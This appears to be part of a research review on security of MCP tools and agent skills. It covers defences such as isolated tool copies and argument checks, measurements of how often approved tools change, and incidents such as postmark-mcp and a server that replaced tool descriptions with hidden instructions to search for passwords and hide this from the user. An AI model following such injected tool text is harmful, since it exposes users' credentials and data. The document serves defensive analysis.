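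5. When a copy finishes, the host destroys it. A tool that needs to remember something between calls must store it through the broker, which keeps separate storage for each level of clearance.

Hidden code in the tool can still run, but the only copy of the tool that can reach the outside service never held the payslip. Aun and colleagues prove that what a destination receives depends only on data it is allowed to receive, whatever the tool's code does. The client doesn't have to recognise the hidden code, and the guarantee covers later releases as well as the approved one.

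Under this approach, the administrator instead approves the company's own list of clearances. That list has to stay valid, and the supplier can't edit it. A supplier's new release can declare an extra destination, but that destination receives no confidential data unless the company has cleared it.

If the copy with both documents tries to send the outside service a different request from the one the other copy sent, the broker blocks it and records the mismatch. The host can later rerun the tool under controlled conditions to find out whether the extra document caused the difference. If it did, the company has evidence against that specific release, and an outsider with the release and the documents can check that evidence.

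### Results and costs

Aun and colleagues wrote 52 signed releases with hidden code and ran them in 51 attack cases, three times each. They planted a unique marker in every confidential item and looked for the markers at destinations that shouldn't have received them.

| Defence | Runs with a detected disclosure, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on the tool's output | 108 (70.6%) |
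| The same, with limits on files and addresses | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One clean copy per call that holds all of the call's data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

The drop from 9 to 0 comes from splitting the data between copies. Germline execution also had no detected disclosures in 91 variants that a language model generated. Aun and colleagues produced all these attacks themselves, however, and their detector recognises only certain ways of encoding a marker. If the proof's assumptions hold, it is better evidence than the test result of 0.

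A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool for every call. Because copies run in turn, a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds. In a harmless test session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy, although a company with more complicated clearances would need more copies. Four official MCP servers ran without changes to their code and returned the same results as before, apart from the time on a clock, but a typical call took 39 to 110 milliseconds instead of 1 to 18. The added delay would be minor for an agent that waits seconds for its language model. The median agent task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 under the other defences.

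### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof that nothing leaks rests on five assumptions:

- each copy can communicate only through the broker, leaving aside signals sent through the timing of requests
- the clean process really contains no user data
- the operating system, the broker, the signature check and the company's labels are all correct
- the name of the tool, its arguments and the names of the documents contain nothing secret
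- the broker treats every reply from a destination as if it contained everything that destination may see.

The evidence about mismatches needs a sixth, that the host controls the clock and the source of random numbers.

The assumption about arguments looks the hardest to satisfy. Agents write arguments themselves, and an agent that copied a salary from a payslip into a search term would place confidential data outside the system's protection. Labeling the data also takes a lot of work, and if somebody labels a payslip "public", germline execution will let it out.

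One copy can signal to another through timing, but this is a smaller worry. Running the copies in turn cut the rate from about 40 bits a second to at most 0.61, which is still enough to leak a short password eventually.

Remote tools don't get the full protection, because the host can't copy a program that runs on the supplier's machine. It can only assume the worst about what the tool's replies contain. In one test, this assumption blocked three public posts based on a harmless remote tool's output, while ordinary labels blocked one. This is a considerable limitation because many MCP servers are remote.

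A tool that keeps its working memory inside its own process will also lose that memory between calls until its developer changes it to use the broker's storage. Germline execution addresses only disclosure, so the invoice tool could still return wrong amounts, which ProbeID might catch, or send a command to delete an invoice, since that command contains no confidential data.

### Checking commands and tracking labels

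To stop a harmful command, the host has to compare it with what the user asked for. The PACE system from Li and colleagues does this immediately before each call. It freezes the arguments, traces where they came from, and works out what the call would do. It then compares those effects with permissions derived from the user's request alone, so text from a tool or the model can't create or widen a permission. For example, if the user asked to look up an invoice, a call that deletes it goes beyond the permission.

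On eight sets of test tasks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons, and it reduced ordinary performance by at most three percentage points. But Li and colleagues tested a more lenient version than the one their proof covers. The tested version can restore some calls that the stricter one would block, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Confinement can also become too strict to work with. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between limiting the data a component receives and tracking restrictions on data as it moves through later steps. Germline execution does both, since each result a copy returns carries the labels of everything the copy received. The agent is supposed to respect those labels when it passes the result on.

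Labels accumulate, a problem security engineers call label creep. Once an agent has read a payslip, everything it writes afterwards may count as HR data, including a reply about office furniture. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents in which labels spread but never came off. With five agents and a task of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending all communication through one coordinator put about 5 percentage points more of the calls under the sensitive label than letting agents talk directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped limit the spread.

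No arrangement fully prevented label creep. The simulation used no language model and assumed the most cautious rules, so real systems may lose less. Gregory and colleagues still conclude that agents need a safe way to remove labels. In the example, someone at the company would have to decide when a summary drawn from payslips is harmless enough to send outside.

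## How often approved tools change, and how often the change is an attack

Every safeguard described so far imposes some burden when a supplier makes a harmless change. Whether the safeguards are worth that burden depends on how often approved tools change and how many of the changes are attacks. Several researchers have measured how often tools change, and their results range from 3.3% to 54.6% because they counted different things over different periods. Only a few changes have been publicly confirmed as attacks.

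### A census of the official registry

Kraishan (2026) downloaded the entire official MCP registry in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server*. The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan compared consecutive versions' entries for the 8,900 servers with more than one version, looking for changes in the description, software packages and remote server addresses.

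Of these servers, 51.1% changed in at least one of the three. Kraishan found a "silent" change in 40.6%, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or the destination changed. Most of these cases were less alarming than the term suggests. A rewritten description always counts as silent, and about nine in ten of the servers in this group had one. The new description also came with a new version record that anybody could look up, although nothing alerted users who had already installed the server.

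Changes of address deserve more attention because someone who trusts a server's name could be sending requests to a different machine, and perhaps to a different operator. For 370 servers (4.2%), the publisher kept the name but pointed the entry at a different host.

These percentages exclude the 12,743 servers with only one version, because Kraishan had no other version to compare. If those servers count as unchanged, about 21% of the whole registry had changed by August 2026, and 1.7% had moved to another host.

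Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan goes too far in concluding from this that a typical review at installation was out of date the same day. The median leaves out every server that never changed, and it counts from a server's first version, not from the day somebody reviewed it. A user who installed a server a month after its first version would have reviewed text that already included the early changes.

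The census's larger limitation, which Kraishan stresses, is that none of its 72,606 records contains tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. A supplier could rewrite every description the model reads without changing anything the census measured.

### The same registry over 89 days

Bharti, whose scanner evaluates registry descriptions, also tracked changes to the registry. The scanner's software checked the registry every four hours and saved a copy whenever something had changed, producing 120 copies between 30 April and 28 July 2026 that covered 19,099 servers. For each server in each copy, Bharti computed one hash of the whole entry and another of the description alone. A server counted as changed if its hash differed from the starting one at any point, even if the publisher later restored the old text.

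Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. The rate for whole entries was steady across three separate 30-day periods, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The figures for 89 days are less certain because the record is barely that long.

An administrator might try to get the monthly figure by a shortcut. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each entry has that chance of changing every day, the share that has changed after 30 days is:

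```
1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30  =  1 − 0.642  =  0.358
```

That is 35.8%, three times what Bharti measured, and the gap widens with time.

| Days | Entries changed, by the shortcut | Entries changed, measured | Descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The daily rate correctly counts changes, but the shortcut assumes they are spread evenly across all servers. In a hypothetical registry of 1,000 servers, 15 change each day. After 30 days, about 360 servers would have changed at least once if each day's 15 were picked at random, but only 15 would have changed if they were the same servers every day.

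Of the 18,748 registry servers that Bharti could follow for long enough, three-quarters never changed, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. The 15,805 changes came from only 4,652 servers.

In July 2026, 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old. This seems to confirm the 35.8%, which makes the mistake harder to spot, but the count includes new servers and servers that release something every few days. Neither group is much use for estimating how many older approvals have lapsed.

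The daily rate gives a roughly accurate estimate of how many re-approval requests to plan for, but not of where they would come from, since a few servers that change often would cause most of them and the majority would cause none.

### Why checking the busiest servers misses most rewritten descriptions

Although changes are concentrated, re-checking only the 5% of servers that had changed most would have missed most of the servers that changed later. Bharti ranked servers by their changes during the first 44 days, then looked at which ones changed afterward. The top 5% of the ranking included 26.0% of the existing servers whose entries changed, but only 19.3% of those whose descriptions changed. A ranking based on the first 60 days did slightly better, at 29.4% and 21.5%.

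Servers that have changed their description before are more likely to change it again. Of those whose description changed in the first half of the record, 13.8% changed it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the rest. Few servers can be judged this way, though, because only 5% had changed their description by day 44.

Out of 1,000 servers, about 50 (5%) have an earlier change, and about 7 of those (13.8%) will change again. About 27 of the other 950 (2.8%) will change. A perfect list of the servers with an earlier change therefore catches 7 of the 34 that will change, or about a fifth. The two rates come from a smaller group of servers than the 5% does, but the result is very close to what Bharti observed. A longer list hardly helps, because the added servers would have no earlier change and there would be no basis for choosing among them.

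The ranking also can't include servers that don't exist yet. About half of the servers whose descriptions changed in the later period had joined the registry after Bharti drew up the ranking. When those are counted, the top 5% of the ranking included only 9% to 12% of all servers with a rewritten description.

New servers are also the most likely to change. Bharti followed one group of 5,594 new servers and found that their rate of change fell by about two-thirds between the first week and the tenth, and by about four-fifths for descriptions alone. An approval given in a server's first week is therefore more likely to lapse soon than one given two months later.

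A program can compare the hashes of all the descriptions, so no one has to choose which ones to check. In the last 30 days of the record, about 39 descriptions changed per day in a registry of about 19,000. Reading only those is far less work than reading the about 2,700 a day needed to cover the whole registry every week. Bharti still recommends an occasional full review to catch new descriptions and anything the comparison missed.

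### Changes to the tools themselves

Administrators approve tool definitions, not registry entries, so the evidence from Liu and colleagues on MCP packages is more relevant. Before building their benchmark, they collected server names from three catalogues and searched npm for matching packages. They downloaded 1,461 packages with their histories and kept the 515 they could still run. These had 9,273 versions, an average of 18 each, and 6,436 different tools.

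By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first versions and removed 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. Modifications include reworded descriptions as well as new arguments. These changes occurred over each package's whole history, which may be a few weeks or more than a year. The total may also be somewhat high for MCP packages in general, because a package that still runs is more likely to have an active developer.

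Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, and the share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. An approved remote tool is much more likely to stop working than to become malicious, so a client that flagged every failure as a possible attack would raise many false alarms.

Even changes that aren't attacks can make an agent perform worse. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 123 servers in ways that imitated real updates, then gave agents the same tasks on the old and new versions. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. The study applied several simulated updates in a row, so a single release would probably have a smaller effect. Still, the results give administrators a reason to review changes apart from the risk of attack.

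### How skills change

Skills have a better-documented history than tools because many of them are in public code repositories. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,500 repositories from a public collection of 138,133 SKILL.md files. These repositories contained 7,959 of the files, and the study rebuilt each file's history from the repository's records. At least 40% of the files had more than one version. The true share is probably higher, because any file in a repository that took too long to copy was counted as unrevised.

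Revisions tend to come in bursts, with a median gap of under three days between versions. But two-thirds of the revisions came more than a week after the first version, by which time someone could well have approved it.

The first and last texts differed for 2,608 skills. Of these skills, 55% gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure, and only 14% changed in ordinary prose alone. The program that sorted the changes missed most of the strict rules and conditional instructions in a hand-checked sample, so 55% may be too low.

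Wang and colleagues also tested skill revisions that added a rule naming a specific command, file or identifier. On tasks where the rule applied, four agents took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often with the new version of the skill than with the old one. Revisions that changed only prose or examples affected how often models followed the existing rules by less than 2 percentage points.

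People who want clients to ask about rewordings less often are right that many edits make little difference. But more than half of the revised skills gained or lost a rule, and an added rule changes what agents do, so a client that accepted all text changes in skills without asking would miss many such changes.

Two other details affect how far the result applies to approvals. About 38% of the revisions had the signature of an AI agent or another automated program, so Metere's concern about agents editing skills is realistic, although these edits were made in repositories rather than during a session. Many skills also explain a project to the agents that work on it, so the person who edited such a file was probably often on the team that used it. That differs from a supplier changing a skill that strangers have installed.

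### Fitting the figures together

The measurements look inconsistent until they are side by side.

| Study | What had to change | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | A server's registry description | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Bharti | Anything in a server's registry entry | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | A skill's instruction file | Its recorded history | At least 40% |
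| Kraishan | The description, packages or addresses of a server with several versions | Up to a year | 51.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | A tool, including its removal | First version to latest | 54.6% |

The two registry studies' results are fairly consistent when calculated with the same denominator. Kraishan found rewritten descriptions at 3,242 servers, or 15% of the registry, over a period of up to a year. Bharti found them at 6.9% of servers in 89 days. The yearly figure is less than four times the quarterly one, as expected, because servers change most when they are new.

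Tools change more than registry entries do. A registry description is short and has little to revise, while one server may offer dozens of tools, each with its own description and arguments. The packages that Ameur and colleagues tracked for SchemaCaps also changed often. An administrator who pins tool definitions can probably expect more than half of the approvals to lapse at some point, but with the requests for re-approval arriving in clusters and mainly from a few suppliers.

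None of these figures counts cases where a tool's behaviour changed but its definition did not. The only comparable evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who recorded responses drifting while version numbers stayed the same.

### Looking for attacks among the changes

Kraishan thinks most of the 370 redirected servers moved for routine reasons, such as a switch to another hosting company, and doesn't call any of them malicious. The registry data doesn't show whether a server was moved or taken over, so 370 is an upper limit on one kind of attack, not an estimate of how many occurred.

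A name might also change hands when its owner gives it up and someone else claims it, as attackers have sometimes done in catalogues of ordinary software. Bharti found 778 occasions on which a server disappeared from the registry and later came back. Only 12 of the returning servers had a new description and 43 had any change in their entry, so most of the disappearances were probably technical glitches. Registry names are also tied to a GitHub account or a web domain, which a stranger would have to control first.

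Kraishan tested for harmful text more directly, by scanning the source code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions like those Invariant Labs had demonstrated. The scanner found none, which puts the statistical upper limit on the true rate at 0.027%.

That limit is too low because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories. Repeating the calculation with that number gives about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. The scanner also recognised only set patterns, so it would have missed disguised instructions, and it read published source code, which may differ from what a remote server sends to clients. The result is good evidence that obvious poisoning is uncommon in the official registry, but weak evidence about rug pulls, since a server can have a clean description when someone scans it and a harmful one later.

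The scanner did find ordinary weaknesses, especially servers open to the network without a login. Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan attributes both to immature development practices, which seems right, so frequent changes suggest a careless publisher more than a hostile one.

### The postmark-mcp package

The best-known harmful update to an MCP server took place in September 2025. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub. An independent developer copied that code into an npm package called postmark-mcp. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

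Postmark confirmed that it had no connection to the package, which impersonated it, and that the harmful code arrived in version 1.0.16, after 15 versions had built trust. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also states that the package turned malicious in that version. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer later deleted the package from npm.

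The dates make postmark-mcp a less typical rug pull than Koi's account suggests. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September, which would mean the package was clean for only two days. Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. For most of the time between the first upload and that date, a new user would have installed the harmful version from the start, so a later comparison would not have shown them a change.

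Nobody knows how many people it affected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth of them were in active use, and estimated about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and it sells a product that detects such packages. Download counts also don't match user counts, because automated systems download packages too.

The attack would have got past several of the safeguards in earlier sections. By Koi's account, the added line was the only change, so comparing tool definitions alone would have found no difference. The server added the extra recipient after the agent made its call, so checking the call's arguments would have shown an ordinary email. Limiting network addresses might not have helped, because the copy could leave through the same email service as the original. Users would have been safe if they had stayed on an approved earlier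 version of the package, or if their client accepted only packages signed by Postmark, which the impostor was not.

### Later cases

A second harmful update came to light within a week. The package @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server let an agent run commands on the user's computer. Koi reports that the original version, published on 6 September 2025, was completely legitimate, and that a hidden backdoor later let an attacker run commands there too. Checkmarx, another security company, independently confirms the finding in its *NPM Malware Alert* and reports the backdoor in versions from 1.0.6 onwards. A Checkmarx researcher reported the package to npm on 1 October 2025, and npm removed it.

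In both packages the attacker changed the program. The clearest real attempt to change a tool's definition after people had begun to use it came almost a year later. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered two harmless tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. After a client had made three calls, the server replaced the tools' descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and keys on the user's machine and to hide the search from the user.

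The harmful text was in the server's code from the start, so nobody had to publish an update, but the effect on the client is the same as a rug pull. A scanner that connects only once would also miss the text because of the delay. Pinning should catch the change, since the new descriptions wouldn't match the stored hashes. The client would have to pin prompts, the ready-made messages that a server can offer, as well as tools, because this server delivered its instructions through both. A rule that ignores changes to descriptions, as SchemaCaps does, could let the new tool text through.

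The campaign seems to have failed. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to other people's projects within 74 minutes. Most would have added the server to the project's configuration. When Fogel checked, no project had merged any of them through GitHub. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, but the server's source code was public, and Fogel's team also saw the switch happen on the live server.

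### Demonstrations and attacks that were harmful from the start

Much of the evidence cited for rug pulls comes from lab tests. Fogel recalls that Invariant Labs staged one in April 2025, using a tool that looked harmless at first and then changed its description so that the agent forwarded a user's WhatsApp messages. The changed schemas in SchemaCaps' tests and the rug pulls in MCPShield's were also staged. These tests show what an attacker could do and are useful for comparing defences, but they can't be counted as incidents.

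Other real cases don't involve a change after approval. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) reports three servers with the same backdoor and about 1,600 downloads in total. Their documentation mentioned that they connected to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package that imitated the name of an official database server and sent information about the user's computer to an outside party as soon as someone installed it, so asking for approval again after a change would not stop a package like this.

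The count of harmful updates may also be incomplete, because security companies tend to find what their scanners look for, and an unannounced change on a remote server might leave no public trace. Koi reported in 2026 that GlassWorm, a self-spreading program first found in code-editor extensions, had reached MCP servers.

For skills, the published studies count malicious skills, not harmful updates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), the multi-platform scan that Bhardwaj cites, examined a single snapshot and left tracking over time to future work. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, but it counted each skill once however many versions it had, so the total doesn't distinguish skills that were harmful from the start from those that became harmful in a later update.

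Two papers hint that most of the malicious skills were harmful from the start. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* notes that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once and republish copies under new names. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from the same marketplace and found that most told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Attackers who can get victims this way have little need to spend months earning trust.

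### What a rare attack means for the person approving

The confirmed cases are therefore two MCP packages that turned harmful in an update, and one server that changed its definitions during use but has no known victims. These are too few to calculate a rate, and nobody has examined every update. Kraishan counted 16,627 changes in the official registry in under a year. If a hundred of those had been undetected attacks, they would make up 0.6% of the total. This comparison is rough because the two packages were on npm and Kraishan counted changes to registry entries, but attacks would be a small share of changes for any realistic number.

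An administrator who approved every change without reading it would thus be right more than 99 times out of 100, so it is easy to fall into the habit without noticing. The number of requests is also a poor measure of how much protection re-approval gives, because approving harmless rewordings protects nobody. Re-approval helps only if the administrator is still reading when the harmful change arrives. In the case of postmark-mcp, the request would also have had to show them the harmful line of code.

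## Whether clients and registries notice a change, and whose job that is

Before an administrator can judge a harmful change, some program has to detect it and show it to them. Most of the MCP software that researchers have examined does neither. When researchers reported this, the makers usually answered that it was someone else's responsibility.

### Eight products and a widened schema

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see whether any asks for approval again when an approved tool's input schema widens, as Desktop Commander's did. They found none that does, but they couldn't tell for two of them.

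Of the eight products, three are software development kits (SDKs), libraries that programmers use to build clients. Four are applications, and one is the scanner mcp-scan. Ameur and colleagues ran four of them against a test server that widened a file-reading tool partway through a session and announced the change. They read the source code of one other and judged the remaining three from documentation.

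| Product | Evidence | What happens when the schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Ran it | Sends calls under the new schema |
| MCP Python SDK | Ran it | Sends calls under the new schema |
| Vercel AI SDK | Ran it | Accepts the change unless the programmer uses the optional drift check |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Ran it | Gives no warning |
| VS Code | Read its source code | Keeps the old approval |
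| Claude Code | Read its documentation | Loads the new definition; permission rules still match the tool's name |
| Claude Desktop | Read its documentation | Not determined |
| Cursor | Read its documentation | Not determined |

The two official MCP SDKs matter most here because many other clients build on them. Both pass a server's change notice only to code that the application's programmer has added to receive it. This is defensible because a library has no user to ask, but re-approval then happens only in applications whose programmers thought to add it.

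VS Code could ask its user about a changed tool, but it derives a tool's identifier from the tool's name, so a new definition under the old name inherits the approval. This happened to the invoice tool on Friday in the earlier timeline.

The results based on documentation are the weakest, because a closed product may do more than its documentation describes. The survey also left out ChatGPT, which has stricter rules for company workspaces, and Zeph, which warns of changed definitions when it reconnects. It therefore shows only that several widely used products miss such changes.

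### Hosts that never ask

A client can ask for approval again only if it asked in the first place, and many don't. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 SDKs. By default, 32 of them have no approval step for ordinary tool calls. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the applications, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n. Seven hosts, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, ask before ordinary calls. Codex CLI decides whether to ask based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code leaves that decision to a language model.

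An AI coding agent traced each host's source code to find these defaults. A second agent from a different company independently traced 20 of the hosts and got the same result for each. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier survey of MCP client applications on GitHub, in which 37.2% had a step that blocks a call until someone approves it. Here, 9 of the 25 applications (36%) have some check by default, counting Qwen Code, which uses a language model as the check.

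The people who run the software can change these defaults. Closed products also seem to require approval more often. Yao and colleagues paired each of the 25 applications with 269 tools that can do lasting damage, such as deleting records, and found that in 60.7% of the pairs the call would run without an approval step. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. That is about what one would expect if all seven require approval by default, though the evidence for them again comes from documentation.

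If nobody approves a tool, there is no approval to preserve, only the user's decision to add the server. That decision usually covers a program or an address, not the text of each tool. Pinning could still report that a tool has changed since the user added the server, but the developer would have to add both a comparison of hashes and a way to ask the user about the change.

The seven hosts that ask before every call leave little time for a tool to change between approval and use, at least until the user chooses "always allow". But each approval covers only that call, not a new description that steers how the agent uses another tool, as in Invariant Labs' email experiment.

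Some hosts use a tool's definition to decide whether to ask for confirmation. VS Code doesn't ask for tools marked as read-only, and Codex CLI doesn't ask for tools marked as read-only and not destructive. A supplier could therefore turn off confirmation by adding the read-only mark after approval. Pinning the whole definition would catch this change, but SchemaCaps would miss it because it prompts when a server drops the read-only hint and not when a server adds it.

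### Frameworks that pass descriptions straight to the model

Many companies build their own agents with a framework, a library that connects a model to its tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the source code of eleven popular frameworks and, for comparison, a setup that uses OpenAI's programming interface directly. All twelve pass a tool's description to the model without checking it. None looks for hidden instructions, limits the description's length or compares a new list of tools with the previous one.

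All twelve frameworks fetch the list of tools at most once per session, so a supplier's change would usually arrive at the start of the next session. To detect it, a framework would have to keep the old definitions, or their hashes, from the previous session.

Shaikh and Montaruli then ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models in each configuration, and the attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time. The success rate varied widely by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, but nine of the twelve configurations fell between 23% and 26%. Two frameworks did better by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios, and AG2 restricts how it executes tool calls.

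They suggest that frameworks store a hash of each description and schema, compare it with later copies, and scan the text for suspicious patterns. They tested only the scan. The scan rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, so it would be a poor substitute for the comparison.

### The Cursor flaw: an approval tied to a name

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in Cursor that shows the danger of storing an approval under a name. Check Point Research, a security company's research group, reported the flaw in July 2025. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

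A Cursor project can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared, but tied the approval only to the entry's name. If the command later changed, Cursor ran the new one, without asking, each time the user opened the project.

Teams often share these files through a code repository. Anyone who could edit the repository could therefore wait for a colleague to approve a harmless command, then replace it with a different one that would run on that colleague's computer under the same approval. The attacker could be a teammate or an intruder and didn't have to be the tool's supplier.

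MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), the new version requires approval every time an entry in the file changes. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the update and found that even an added space now triggers an approval request.

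Cursor's fix applies the same rule as pinning, but so strictly that even a change in spacing triggers it. It probably causes few interruptions, since people edit a configuration file much less often than suppliers edit tool definitions.

The fix protects the command that starts a server but not the definitions the server sends afterwards. If the supplier of the invoice tool rewrites its description, the configuration file stays the same, so this rule doesn't make Cursor ask for approval. Cursor's documentation describes a list of allowed tools by name but not what happens when one of them changes, which is why Ameur and colleagues couldn't classify it.

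### What OpenAI does after review

OpenAI has detailed rules for changes after review, and they differ between a company's own connections and the public directory.

OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot for servers that a company connects to its own ChatGPT workspace. ChatGPT records the available tools and their inputs when an administrator first approves the server, and uses that record until an administrator reviews and publishes an update. On the enterprise and education plans, an administrator who refreshes the list sees a comparison of the old and new versions of any changed actions, and new actions start switched off. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says administrators can also choose in advance how to handle new actions.

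Keeping a snapshot of the approved text avoids much of the disruption that pinning causes. In the one-word edit described earlier, the client withheld the invoice tool until Monday because the texts no longer matched. A client with a snapshot could have kept showing the model the approved text, and the agent could have kept looking up invoices all weekend without anyone approving the new wording.

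A snapshot fixes what the model reads but not what the tool does. Calls still go to the supplier's live server, as a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains for published apps. Calls can also fail if the supplier makes an incompatible change. When that happens, ChatGPT doesn't prompt the user to update or tell administrators that the app needs a review, so they have to work out the cause themselves.

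OpenAI is less strict with its public directory of plugins, which may contain MCP connections, skills or both. According to its *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each published server daily, and eligible changes to the server's tools go live once they pass automated checks. If the checks flag a change, ChatGPT keeps using the old metadata while the developer corrects the problem or appeals to the review team. The scan checks each tool separately, so one suspicious edit needn't hold up changes to the others.

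OpenAI seems to have been stricter in the past. The forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission* quotes guidelines under which the names, signatures and descriptions of published tools were "locked for safety" and any change required another review. In another thread, *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why a small edit to one description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT. The reply was that published tool metadata was a reviewed snapshot and that the edit needed a new submission.

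The newer rule gets corrections to users sooner, but a harmful rewording that passes the automated checks can go live without anyone reading it. Supporters of pinning see this risk in any rule that relies on a program to recognise harmless edits.

Skills in the same directory get more scrutiny. To change one, the developer must upload a new package, which goes through its own checks and review. The difference is hard to justify by risk, because a model follows skill text and tool descriptions in much the same way. A more likely reason is that OpenAI can hold back a skill package, whereas a server is already running on the developer's machines.

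A developer also can't change a published server's address through the normal update process and has to contact support. This prevents the kind of address change that Kraishan found for 370 servers in the official MCP registry.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and Docker

Ameur and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code refreshes its list when a server announces a change, and Claude Desktop lets users approve each tool. By their account, the Claude Desktop documentation doesn't explain how a change affects that approval. They report nothing like OpenAI's snapshot in the documentation for either product.

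The same MCP server gets a different level of protection depending on which Microsoft product it is used with. VS Code carries an existing approval over to a changed definition, while the pre-release Windows registry described earlier requires a new signed package if a description is reworded. The documentation for AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, treats MCP servers as trusted.

Docker reviews the source code of the servers it builds before a new version reaches users. This could stop a harmful line of code like the one in postmark-mcp, which comparing tool definitions would not reveal. It doesn't help when a supplier changes a remote server directly.

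An edit to a skill can also affect permissions. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Claude Code's documentation, a skill for saving code changes that lists three commands the agent may run without asking. If the host's policy accepts the list, the permission lasts for one turn, though the instructions can stay in the model's context for longer. An edit that adds a fourth command could therefore let the agent run it without the permission prompt the user expected. The paper recommends that any lasting revision to a skill go through acceptance again.

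### Five reports and five rejections

The dispute over responsibility is unusually well documented because Shaikh and Montaruli published the replies they received when they reported their findings. They filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five.

The MCP SDK project replied that hosts have to guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, since an attacker would control any notice of a change. LangChain, whose framework is the most downloaded of those studied, replied that its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies, and added, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft, answering for AutoGen, pointed out that an attacker would already have to control the server. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other service, but agreed to make its documentation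 clearer.

Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they leave a gap. The SDK project relies on hosts to review calls, and most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined don't do this by default. Microsoft and deepset assume in their replies that someone vetted the server, but at best that person vetted only the version they saw.

Server developers also leave the job to others. Yao and colleagues quote the developer instructions for one server, which skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Some servers do request confirmation through elicitation, an MCP feature for sending the user a question through the host. Of 168 destructive tools that did this by default, 130 could still run without a human answer if the host couldn't relay the question.

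### The case for protocol rules and registry records

A protocol rule could apply to every client and set a common format. Each developer who wants to pin definitions now has to choose which fields to hash and how to normalise them. Shaikh and Montaruli want the specification to let clients require descriptions to stay unchanged between sessions, with an alert when a hash differs. Yao and colleagues propose letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server could refuse a dangerous call only when nobody had been asked to approve it.

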